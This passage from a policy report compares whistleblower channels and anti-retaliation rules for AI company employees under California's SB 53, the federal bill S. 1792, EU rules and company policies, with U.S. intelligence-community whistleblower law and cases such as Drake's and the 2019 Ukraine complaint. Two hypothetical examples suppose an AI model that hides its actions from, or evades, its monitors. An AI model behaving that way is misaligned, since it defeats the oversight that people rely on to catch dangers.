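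During the initial review of a hotline call, the Attorney General and any agency that receives it must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI's claim that the external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality is therefore too strong for the hotline. The rule does not extend beyond the initial review or mention warnings sent by letter or email.

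SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so competitors and journalists cannot obtain them by request. But the Attorney General may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Attorney General must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but this list does not include the employee's identity.

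California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents and their summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

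SB 53 does not name the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for employees' warnings about catastrophic risk. If the company has broken a law, section 1102.5 protects a report to any government agency, including this one. If it has not, a covered employee who warns the Attorney General is protected, but one who sends the same warning to the Office of Emergency Services may not be.

The Act also does not define "federal authority". LawAI thinks the term might not include members of Congress, and Luskin finds this unclear. LawAI also says that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An agency could act if the danger also fell within its usual work, as the SEC could if a company had misled investors.

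| Recipient | Does SB 53 protect a covered employee's warning if no law is broken? | What the recipient must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's anonymous process | Yes, with reasonable cause | Update the employee monthly, and share reports with officers and directors quarterly | Fix, delay or withdraw the model |
| California's Attorney General | Yes, with reasonable cause | Refer hotline calls to an appropriate authority | Pass the report to other parts of government |
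| Office of Emergency Services | No | Nothing specific to employees' warnings | Review a report of a critical safety incident |
| Federal authority | Yes, with reasonable cause, though Congress may not count | Nothing under SB 53 | Use whatever powers it already has |

If no law has been broken, the company is the only recipient in the table with clear power to stop the danger. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer breaches its duties under SB 53, so a warning is more useful if it identifies any published safety promise the company has broken.

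From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of these warnings, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. The Attorney General's report will cover only the employee warnings that the office has reviewed. SB 53 does not require it to give outcomes or the time each case took, both of which Ganz and Koch recommend. Even so, California will require more than federal law requires of the ICIG, whose reports need not count complaints.

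Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that how well the channels work will depend heavily on how state officials run them. Ziosi's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, listed how to sort information about AI incidents among the design choices that would shape California's approach for years. It also called for the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. An employee who sends the Attorney General a technical warning relies on both the sorting and the state's ability to evaluate AI systems.

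### Recipients in the federal proposals

S. 1792 names more outside recipients. Under the bill, employees may report to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects employees who testify in or help with an official investigation related to such a report.

Under this bill, an AI engineer could go straight to a senator without telling the company. The senator could question the company's executives in public, and a committee could demand documents, but neither could order the company to withdraw a model. The bill also would not require the senator's office to reply, keep the engineer's name secret or find someone who understands the evidence.

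S. 1792 would make it safer for employees to send warnings about AI, but it would not require any agency to accept or investigate them, or require companies to run an anonymous reporting process. The Labor Department would handle complaints of retaliation but not the danger the employee had reported.

S. 1792 is less strict than SB 53 about who must receive an internal report. It protects a report to any individual working for the employer whom the reporter "reasonably believes" has authority to investigate or address the problem. SB 53 requires the colleague to be a covered employee who actually has that authority. If an engineer reports a danger to a compliance officer who has no role in managing safety incidents, the company could argue that SB 53 does not apply. LawAI, however, reads SB 53 as clearly prohibiting retaliation against anyone entitled to use the anonymous process, whoever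 runs it.

The Great American AI Act draft borrows civil service rules that allow a wide choice of recipients. It could therefore allow more recipients than S. 1792 or the Grassley-Coons amendment, but only if courts applied those rules to private workers.

Some AI companies have outside safety assessors working on their premises in late 2026. SB 53 does not name assessors as recipients of protected disclosures. They are not usually the employee's manager, and they are not covered employees if another organisation employs them. S. 1792 might cover a conversation with an assessor whom the company pays, as someone "working for the employer". That phrase is harder to apply to an assessor who takes no money from the company, so employees could have the least protection when they speak to the most independent assessors. An employee who wants to tell an assessor something confidential would need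 the company's permission or a clear contract term.

### The European reporting tool

The European Union's AI Office both receives whistleblowers' reports and has the power to act on them. The office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In late 2025 it launched a secure reporting tool, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* mentions. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

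The EU's reporting tool opened before August 2026, when the EU's general whistleblower directive began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months, according to Ganz and Koch. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for the Attorney General. The directive also protects many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and those who help a whistleblower.

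The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models also took effect in August 2026. The office can require documents from developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce serious risks, and fine them.

Like section 1102.5, the European rules cover breaches of law and not every danger. This limit matters less in practice because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who sees that the company has ignored a serious danger can often describe this as a breach of that duty.

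An engineer in San Francisco gains less from the European system. The AI Office could act on the engineer's report if the model were on sale in Europe, but European law might not stop a Californian employer from firing the engineer. SB 53 and S. 1792 do not name foreign regulators as recipients. The engineer would be safer sending the same information to California's Attorney General, who has less power to address the danger.

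### What companies promise in their own policies

OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, had been running since that April, according to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* web page. Transformer criticised the 2024 version of the policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

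OpenAI replaced its 2024 policy in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI and a group of experts had reviewed the earlier policy and sent OpenAI criticisms, some of which the new version addressed.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers more people and subjects than SB 53. It applies to employees, interns, agents and others who provide services to the company. They may raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, with no minimum number of deaths. They may also report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, without telling OpenAI. These are company promises, so a contractor who relies on them may not have a claim under SB 53 if OpenAI breaks them.

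OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that they are, or refer the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

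This approach makes some sense, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model is ready for release, and one compliance officer should not overrule them. But an employee may be worried because the right people have all the information and are still making a bad decision. In that case, the review could end without anyone outside the management chain looking at the danger.

In the policy, OpenAI also promises only to tell the reporter when a safety review has finished. Under SB 53, a large developer must give covered employees monthly updates whatever its policy says, but an employee who reads only the policy might not know to expect them. Staff may report to the authorities, but the policy lists taking documents outside OpenAI's systems as theft "unless protected by law". Employees who want to send evidence with a warning must work out for themselves whether that exception applies.

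Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers suspected failures to follow the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments on managing the risks of its models. AIWI stresses that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because unpublished policies cover lawbreaking and other misconduct. Unlike SB 53, it appears to let research partners and evaluation organisations report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists an anonymous channel for reporting failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, and a general forum for safety concerns.

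Outsiders know less about the other companies:

- xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private. Its explanation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), was that the policy applied only to xAI employees. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) still recorded it as private.
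- Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did not answer when Transformer asked in late 2025 whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies.

xAI's reason is weak. OpenAI's policy also applies only to people who work for OpenAI, and publishing it allowed outside experts to find faults that the company could correct. Job applicants, too, might want to know how a company treats warnings before they join.

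Even a published policy does not show whether the reporting channel works. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer published its article, and OpenAI's January 2026 policy does not include such a commitment.

### Whether staff trust the channels

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. The group campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the claim is plausible because some companies keep theirs secret. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

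Companies' lobbying may add to the distrust. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, and Transformer found that no individual AI company had overtly opposed it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen sources described to Axios a dangerous and widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. SB 53's channels had been open for almost eleven months by then. The report shows that official channels have not kept such concerns within the companies and the government. It does not prove that the channels failed, because some of the sources may have used them as well.

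Ganz and Koch cite research finding that, in other industries, whistleblowers uncovered 40 percent of fraud and internal audits uncovered 16.5 percent. Those figures support having a channel, but AI companies may not see the same results, because a warning about a model may depend on a disputed prediction rather than on evidence any investigator can recognise, such as a false invoice. The person who receives such a warning needs technical skill as well as the employee's trust.

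### AI employees on classified contracts

An AI company employee who works on a classified government contract owes a duty of secrecy to both the company and the government. California's Attorney General can receive company secrets but has no general right to receive classified information. S. 1792 would not change this, because it protects only a "lawful act", and giving classified information to an uncleared official is usually unlawful.

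Suppose an engineer discovers that a model hides its actions from its monitors, both in the company's ordinary tests and in a classified system at an intelligence agency. The engineer could take the ordinary test results to the Attorney General if they contained nothing classified. The engineer could disclose details of the classified system only to cleared recipients, such as the agency's inspector general, the ICIG or, under the rules for secure contact, the congressional intelligence committees.

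The main federal protection depends on which agency the company is working for:

| Customer | Main protection for the company's employees | Recipients outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency | Title VI, which Congress extended to contractors in 2018 | Inspectors general, the intelligence committees and senior intelligence officials |
| Another part of the Defense Department | Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code | Inspectors general, members of Congress, GAO, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement and courts |
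| A civilian agency | Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code | Much the same list |

The two laws for ordinary contractors also protect reports to a company official responsible for investigating misconduct. They cover a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, as well as lawbreaking and gross mismanagement of the contract. An engineer on a federal contract may therefore have a right to report such dangers even if a colleague working on a consumer chatbot does not. Neither law allows the engineer to give classified information to anyone not cleared to receive it, and both exclude work for intelligence agencies.

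SB 53 adds little for these employees. It excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract required employees to report safety problems only to the contracting agency, the company could argue that the contract overrode their right to warn California's Attorney General. An employee might not be able to check this with a lawyer, because the contract could be classified.

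## Exposure and punishment of people who used the channels

An employer that cannot identify a whistleblower cannot easily punish them, so reporting channels usually come with a promise to protect the employee's name. The recipient of a confidential report knows the name and agrees not to share it, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know it. Intelligence employees who use the urgent-concern procedure rely mostly on confidentiality, because the inspector general needs to question them and update them on the complaint. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously. An employer may still identify the employee if someone who knows the name discloses it or if the contents of the report reveal who wrote it.

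### The forms reprisal takes

| Form | Intelligence employee | AI company employee |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | Loss of the security clearance | Removal from a project or from internal systems |
| Reassignment | Transfer, demotion or a significant change in duties | A move away from safety work or the newest models |
| Dismissal | Loss of the job, sometimes after loss of the clearance | Loss of the job and of equity not yet earned |
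| Investigation | A leak inquiry, an FBI search or an order to take psychiatric tests | An internal leak inquiry |
| Prosecution | Charges of mishandling classified information | Charges only for deliberate theft of trade secrets, though the company may sue |

An agency can present the loss of a clearance as a routine security decision. In October 2024 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that a Navy official had recommended revoking a complainant's access to classified information as a reprisal. The recommendation contained inaccuracies, and the official had a motive to retaliate.

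Whistleblower law does not forbid everything in the table. PPD-19's list of personnel actions, which DeVine reproduces, includes dismissal, demotion, performance evaluations and orders for psychiatric testing. Title VI has a similar list and also protects clearances. Neither list includes opening an investigation or asking prosecutors to bring charges. Congress included retaliatory investigations in the separate law for members of the armed forces and could have done the same for civilian intelligence staff.

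The federal AI bills have gaps too. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether a court would treat taking back an employee's equity as retaliation, since the value of shares in a private company is uncertain. The bills would also not protect unpaid outside researchers who test models. A company can punish them by suspending their accounts under its terms of service.

### The Trailblazer complaint

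In 2002 four people complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an NSA programme to build a large system for exploiting digital networks. William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis had recently retired from the NSA. Diane Roark had overseen the agency as a staff member of the House Intelligence Committee. They believed the NSA had neglected ThinThread, a cheaper system developed inside the agency.

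Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, supported the complaint. He had already taken his concerns to NSA leaders and to members of Congress and their staff, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016). Because he still worked at the agency, he asked the inspector general's office to keep his participation anonymous. The office knew who he was, so he was relying on it to keep his identity confidential.

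The inspector general's auditors worked on the case from April 2003 to May 2004. Their classified report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, 2004), lists the complainants' allegations, including that Trailblazer had wasted money and that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and modified studies. Officials redacted the public copy so heavily that readers cannot see how much money the complainants thought the NSA had wasted.

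Two of the main findings are public. The Project on Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes the auditors' conclusion that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence. The auditors also warned that the agency might be developing a less capable long-term system that would take longer and cost significantly more. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General noted that a July 2001 outside study for the House Intelligence Committee had already judged Trailblazer poorly executed. NSA managers disagreed with much of the audit, rejecting two recommendations and accepting four others only in part, according to its covering memo.

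Many of the people interviewed for the audit asked not to be named because they feared reprisal by management. The audit's opening pages advertise a hotline with a promise that the identity of each caller "is fully protected", but the law let an inspector general reveal a name when an investigation made that unavoidable.

The audit supported much of the complaint, but the people behind it later became suspects in a leak investigation. In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, and in November they searched Drake's. The agents were looking for whoever had told the New York Times about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, which the newspaper revealed in December 2005. Prosecutors never charged the first four. The complaint may not be what made them suspects, because all five were known critics of the NSA's leadership and investigators could have heard of them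 in other ways.

Drake had also talked to a Baltimore Sun reporter about wasteful NSA programmes, separately from the official complaint and outside the protected channels. The Justice Department charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Officials Now Under Justice Department Probe* (2016) describes the case as a prosecution for speaking to the reporter, but the Espionage Act charges were for keeping national defence information without permission, not for giving it to the newspaper. According to POGO, most of these charges involved documents associated with his cooperation with the audit.

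In June 2011, prosecutors dropped the felony charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding the authorised use of a computer. He had already lost his government job. PPD-19, which was issued more than a year later, would have given him a claim if the NSA had punished him for helping the auditors, but it would not have protected him from prosecution for keeping classified documents, even ones related to an audit.

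### John Crane's allegation

John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Defense Department, alleged in a 2016 book by the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that former colleagues in the inspector general's office had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department. He also alleged that they withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after Drake's indictment, then lied to a federal judge about it. Crane handled whistleblower cases at the office from 2004 until 2013, when his superiors forced him out, according to The Nation.

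During the prosecution, Drake's lawyers asked for records of his cooperation with the audit. The Justice Department told the judge that most of the paper copies had been destroyed under a standard policy, the South China Morning Post reported. Drake's later lawyers said they had learned that the inspector general's office destroyed the papers outside normal policy, to impede the case. The NSA denied retaliating against him.

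In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower disclosures from federal employees, found a "substantial likelihood" that Crane's information showed a possible violation of law. This finding required an investigation but did not establish that anyone had broken the law. The Justice Department's inspector general investigated and found no evidence that the Defense Department office had improperly destroyed documents related to the audit.

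The Special Counsel accepted that result in September 2018, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018), although his staff had been concerned about how the office preserved records. In October 2018, the National Archives closed the inquiry that Wester (2015) had opened there into the alleged destruction of records. Its closing letter quoted the finding that the office had preserved all records supporting the audit and lawfully destroyed only duplicates and unrelated papers.

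Crane accused the investigators of shielding misconduct by inspectors general. Henry Shelley, the office's former general counsel and one of the people Crane had accused, said the outcome vindicated him.

The official findings strongly rebut the allegation about documents, but they do not settle whether anyone gave Drake's name to prosecutors. The charges the Office of Special Counsel referred for investigation were impeding an investigation and making false statements about document destruction. Government Executive reports no ruling on the alleged naming, so that part of Crane's account remains unproven.

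### Who has to keep a name secret

The Inspector General Act forbids an inspector general from revealing the name of an employee who complains, unless the employee consents or the disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. The 2010 law that created the ICIG has the same exceptions, but also lets the ICIG give the name to a Justice Department official responsible for deciding whether to prosecute. This additional exception is not limited to prosecutions of the person accused in the complaint, so it could apply when prosecutors are considering charges against the whistleblower.

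Congress imposed these rules only on the inspector general who handles the complaint. DeVine points out that they give no protection if a journalist or a member of Congress learns the whistleblower's name and publishes it. Other offices also see complaints. Within about three weeks of the 2019 complaint's arrival, officials working for the DNI, the White House Counsel and the Justice Department had all dealt with it. Officials who never saw a name might still have guessed the author from the details.

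Other laws offer limited protection against exposure. The Privacy Act generally stops agencies from releasing personal records without consent, but it has exceptions, including one for disclosures to Congress. The ICIG must withhold a complainant's name from people who request records under the Freedom of Information Act. A separate law protects the identities of undercover intelligence officers, so it helps only whistleblowers who work undercover.

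In 2022 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed to forbid anyone from wilfully revealing a whistleblower's identity as a reprisal. The whistleblower could have sued after completing an administrative claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2022). The House committee's bill had no such provision. In March 2024 DeVine still listed a right to anonymity, and a remedy for those who lose it, as open questions for Congress.

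He also asked how anonymity would affect the rights of the accused. Officials facing a serious allegation have a fair reason to want to know whether the accuser holds a grudge. That reason is strongest when the case depends on the accuser's word, and weaker when investigators can check the allegation against independent evidence, as they could in 2019 after the White House released a record of the president's call.

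### After the Ukraine complaint

The 2019 complainant had told the ICIG's office about becoming a target of "right-wing bloggers" and conspiracy theorists. That autumn Trump demanded to meet his accuser, and some of his supporters circulated a name. During the impeachment trial in January 2020, Senator Rand Paul submitted a question naming a person whom some media outlets had linked to the complaint. Chief Justice John Roberts, who was presiding, declined to read it aloud. Paul then read it to reporters. The ICIG's duty of confidentiality did not bind any of these people.

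Trump removed Atkinson, the inspector general who had found the complaint credible, in April 2020. Trump told Congress that he had lost confidence in Atkinson, and the next day he accused Atkinson of taking a fake report to Congress. Trump immediately put him on leave for the 30-day notice period. Atkinson said he believed he was fired for carrying out his legal duties. The laws against reprisal protect employees who make complaints but do not stop a president from removing the inspector general who handles one.

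Six years later, Gabbard's office asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges. It sent the referral on 15 April 2026 and confirmed that it concerned "one or more former employees" of the intelligence community, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). Fox News had reported that the targets were Atkinson and the complainant.

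Gabbard had set out her case two days earlier in ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). She accused people within the intelligence community of manufacturing a conspiracy, on these main grounds:

- The complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the call. Atkinson interviewed only the complainant, a friend of the complainant and two character references, and never asked for the record of the call.
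- The complainant was a registered Democrat who had worked with Biden on Ukraine. The friend had co-written the January 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which Gabbard calls a hoax.
- The complainant did not tell Atkinson's investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic staff of the House Intelligence Committee, and admitted it only in October 2019, after press reports.
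- Atkinson went to Congress even though the Justice Department had concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern.

Atkinson knew at the time that the account was secondhand and had noted signs of possible political bias, but he had to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible. ODNI's release also states that he sent the complaint to Congress. According to DeVine, he only notified the committees of his dispute with the acting DNI, who forwarded the complaint later.

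The undisclosed contact with committee staff is the most serious of Gabbard's grounds. Employees may take concerns to the intelligence committees, but knowingly giving federal investigators a false answer can be a crime. Atkinson testified that his team had asked who else knew about the disclosure, and the complainant did not mention the staff. ODNI calls the omission a lie. It could have been deliberate or a misunderstanding, and the complainant later called the ICIG's office to correct it. Prosecutors normally have five years to charge someone with a false statement, so the period for an August 2019 interview ended in 2024, although they might try to extend it by alleging a longer conspiracy.

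Senator Mark Warner said in *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026), released by his office on 16 April, that the referral appeared to be retaliation for whistleblowing. He added that Gabbard had promised Congress under oath to guard against such reprisals. She was the subject of a whistleblower's complaint at the time.

Title VI's list of personnel actions might not cover the referral even if it was retaliation, but the 2010 law on complaints to the ICIG is broader. It forbids any "action constituting a reprisal" by an employee in a position to take one, unless the complainant knew the complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true. The complainant would lose this protection if Gabbard could show that the allegations were invented, but a false answer about who else knew of the complaint would not make the complaint itself false.

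The Justice Department did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether it had received the referral. The department was also running a wider investigation into whether former officials had conspired against Trump. Prosecutors were still issuing subpoenas in that investigation in September, after its lead prosecutor left (PBS News, *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas*, 2026). A second prosecutor resigned later that month (Associated Press, *Second prosecutor resigns from Justice Department 'grand conspiracy' probe targeting Trump foes*, 2026). It is unclear whether the referral became part of this investigation or led to any other action. Even without charges, a referral can force its targets to hire lawyers. It also shows current employees that a complaint can put them at risk of prosecution more than six years later.

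### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Disputes over reprisal at AI companies have mostly concerned dismissal. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

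OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

Like Drake, Aschenbrenner had raised a concern internally and shared information with outsiders. S. 1792 would probably protect his memo to the board, because the bill covers weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would not protect sending a document to outside researchers, because they are not among its approved recipients. A company that wants to punish an employee for an internal report can cite an outside disclosure as the reason, but companies also need to be able to act against real leaks by people who have reported problems.

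Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, acknowledge that it would be almost impossible to prove the dismissal was retaliation. The timing is some evidence of retaliation, but it does not rule out the company's explanation.

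Even if the executive could prove retaliation, California law might not protect her unless she had reported a suspected violation of law, because a consumer product's danger to children would rarely meet SB 53's catastrophic-risk test. She would have a better chance under the danger test in S. 1792.

### Why an anonymous form may not hide its author

An AI employee can try to avoid these disputes by reporting anonymously. Suppose only the five engineers who tested a model know that it evaded a monitor, and one of them reports this through the company's anonymous form. A manager who reads the report can narrow the author down to those five people.

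The report mentions a remark from a meeting that two of the engineers missed. That leaves three suspects, each with about a 33 percent chance of having written it. One of the three had raised the same concern with the manager a week earlier. If the manager thinks this engineer is eight times as likely to have written the report as either of the others, the probability is 8 ÷ (8 + 1 + 1), or 80 percent. The manager is now fairly confident who wrote the report, even though the software did not fail.

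On these numbers, there is a 20 percent chance that the manager is wrong and one of the other two engineers wrote the report, so the company might punish someone who never used the form. If the manager has guessed correctly, the company can still claim that it did not know who wrote the report, which makes it harder for that person to prove retaliation.

Whoever receives the report can remove revealing details before passing it on, but this may not help much. Without the remark from the meeting, all five engineers are suspects again, but the one who had complained earlier still has a probability of 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or 67 percent, of being the source. If 50 people had known about the test result, that probability would fall to 8 ÷ (8 + 49), or 14 percent.

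If only five people have access to a secret programme, anyone trying to find out who made an anonymous complaint about it starts with five suspects. The need-to-know rule limits how far intelligence agencies can expand that group. A company has more freedom to protect its employees' anonymity by sharing safety results more widely inside the organisation, although this also makes it easier for secrets to leak.

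## Who judges a retaliation claim, and what the employee can win

A ban on reprisal protects employees only if it can be enforced, which requires rules on who decides a claim, who must prove what, whether the decision binds the employer, how long it takes and what the employee receives. Under SB 53, an AI worker can take a retaliation claim to court. S. 1792 would send the claim to the Labor Department first, and then to a federal jury if the department is slow. An intelligence employee's claim stays within the executive branch, and the head of the agency where the reprisal took place can decline to correct it.

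| | Intelligence employee | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency and its inspector general, then perhaps a panel of three inspectors general | A California court | The Labor Department, then perhaps a federal jury |
| What the employer must prove once the employee has linked the report to the punishment | That it would have acted anyway, with a weaker standard for clearances | That it would have acted anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | The same as SB 53 |
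| Whether the result binds the employer | A panel's recommendation does not | Yes | Yes |
| How long it takes | Up to about 18 months after the agency's own decision | No deadline, but a court can give temporary relief early | The worker may go to court after 180 days without a final decision |
| What the employee can win | Restoration to the old position, if the agency head agrees | Injunctions and legal fees, and probably damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

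### From the agency to the external panel

An intelligence employee has to bring a retaliation claim inside the agency first. If the reprisal affected the employee's job, the agency's inspector general investigates and may recommend a correction. Under PPD-19, as DeVine explains, the agency head must carefully consider the recommendation but does not have to accept it.

If the reprisal affected a security clearance, the employee has 90 days from notice of the decision to appeal within the agency. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which contains most intelligence law, requires agencies to let these employees keep their government employment during the appeal where practicable. If the appeal succeeds, the agency must restore the employee's position as nearly as it reasonably can, and may also award back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages.

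An agency can postpone this appeal by suspending the clearance instead of revoking it. Under the U.S. Code, an employee cannot appeal a suspension that the agency imposes to investigate, if it lasts no more than a year. The agency head can extend the suspension by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. An employee could therefore spend a year unable to do classified work before gaining any right to challenge the decision.

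After finishing the agency's process, the employee can ask the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) for an external review, which the ICIG may refuse. The ICIG's *External Review Panel Procedures* (2020) tell the ICIG to look for a material error of fact or law, new evidence or a basic unfairness before convening a panel. A panel of three inspectors general, normally chaired by the ICIG, hears the claim, and nobody may judge a case from their own agency. The procedures require a computer to pick the other two members at random. The panel may work from the existing file or gather its own evidence.

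The panel then works through four questions:

1. Did the employee make a protected disclosure?
2. Did the agency take, threaten or withhold an action affecting the employee's job or clearance?
3. Was the disclosure a contributing factor, meaning one of the reasons for the action, even if not the main one?
4. Would the agency have done the same thing without the disclosure?

The agency has to prove its answer to the fourth question. In a case about a job, it needs clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard that courts don't define as a fixed percentage. In a case about a clearance, it needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, and the panel must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat. Evidence of a 60 percent chance that the agency would have acted anyway is therefore enough to defend the loss of a clearance,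 but probably not a dismissal. An agency that wants to remove a troublesome employee has an easier case to defend if it acts against the clearance first.

The external stage is slow even when everyone meets the deadlines:

| Step | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Employee asks for a review after the agency's final decision | 60 days |
| Agency's inspector general hands over the file | 30 days |
| ICIG decides whether to convene a panel | 90 days |
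| ICIG announces the decision | 14 days |
| Panel completes its review | 270 days |
| Agency head responds | 90 days |
| Total | 554 days |

The total holds only if the ICIG needs no further documents. It also leaves out the agency's own review, which PPD-19 limits to 240 days, according to The Daily Beast's *US Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*. With that review, the process can take 794 days, or about two years and two months. The limits used to be shorter. Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016) listed 45 days for the first assessment, 180 for the panel and 90 for the agency's response, or 315 in total. Those three stages now have a combined limit of 450 days.

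If the panel finds a reprisal, it can recommend that the agency return the employee to the position they would have held otherwise, or reconsider their clearance. The agency head must give the recommendation "full consideration" and report back within 90 days, but can comply with the law by reporting that nothing will change. If the agency head sends no report, the DNI must tell the president.

The Project On Government Oversight's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* objects that this leaves enforcement to the people who allowed the retaliation. The group wants independent adjudicators with power to grant relief. It is reasonable not to give that power to inspectors general, who are supposed to examine how an agency runs, not run it. But this does not rule out a separate judge or board, which most other federal employees already have.

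### Why the courts stay out

Congress gave intelligence employees no right to sue over a reprisal. It left enforcement of the ban on job reprisals to the president, and DeVine notes that the clearance provisions of Title VI allow neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court had already made clearance decisions difficult to challenge. The Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, then removed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' disputes. The Court held that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed the proper procedure. The board could not decide whether Egan deserved the clearance, because predicting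 who might reveal secrets was a judgement for the executive branch.

Egan was not a whistleblower, but in *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000) a federal appeals court applied the same rule to an employee who said his clearance was suspended in retaliation for whistleblowing. To decide his claim, the board would have had to examine whether the agency's security reasons were genuine, which *Egan* did not allow.

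Under the decision, Congress could in principle still authorise review by statute, because the Court described judges as reluctant to intervene in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A president might argue that the Constitution forbids such review. In 2012 a U.S. Senate report acknowledged that most intelligence whistleblowers, and employees who lost clearances in retaliation, lacked a remedy. Earlier versions of the 2012 act would have let them appeal to a federal court. The final act omitted this, and President Obama issued PPD-19 instead.

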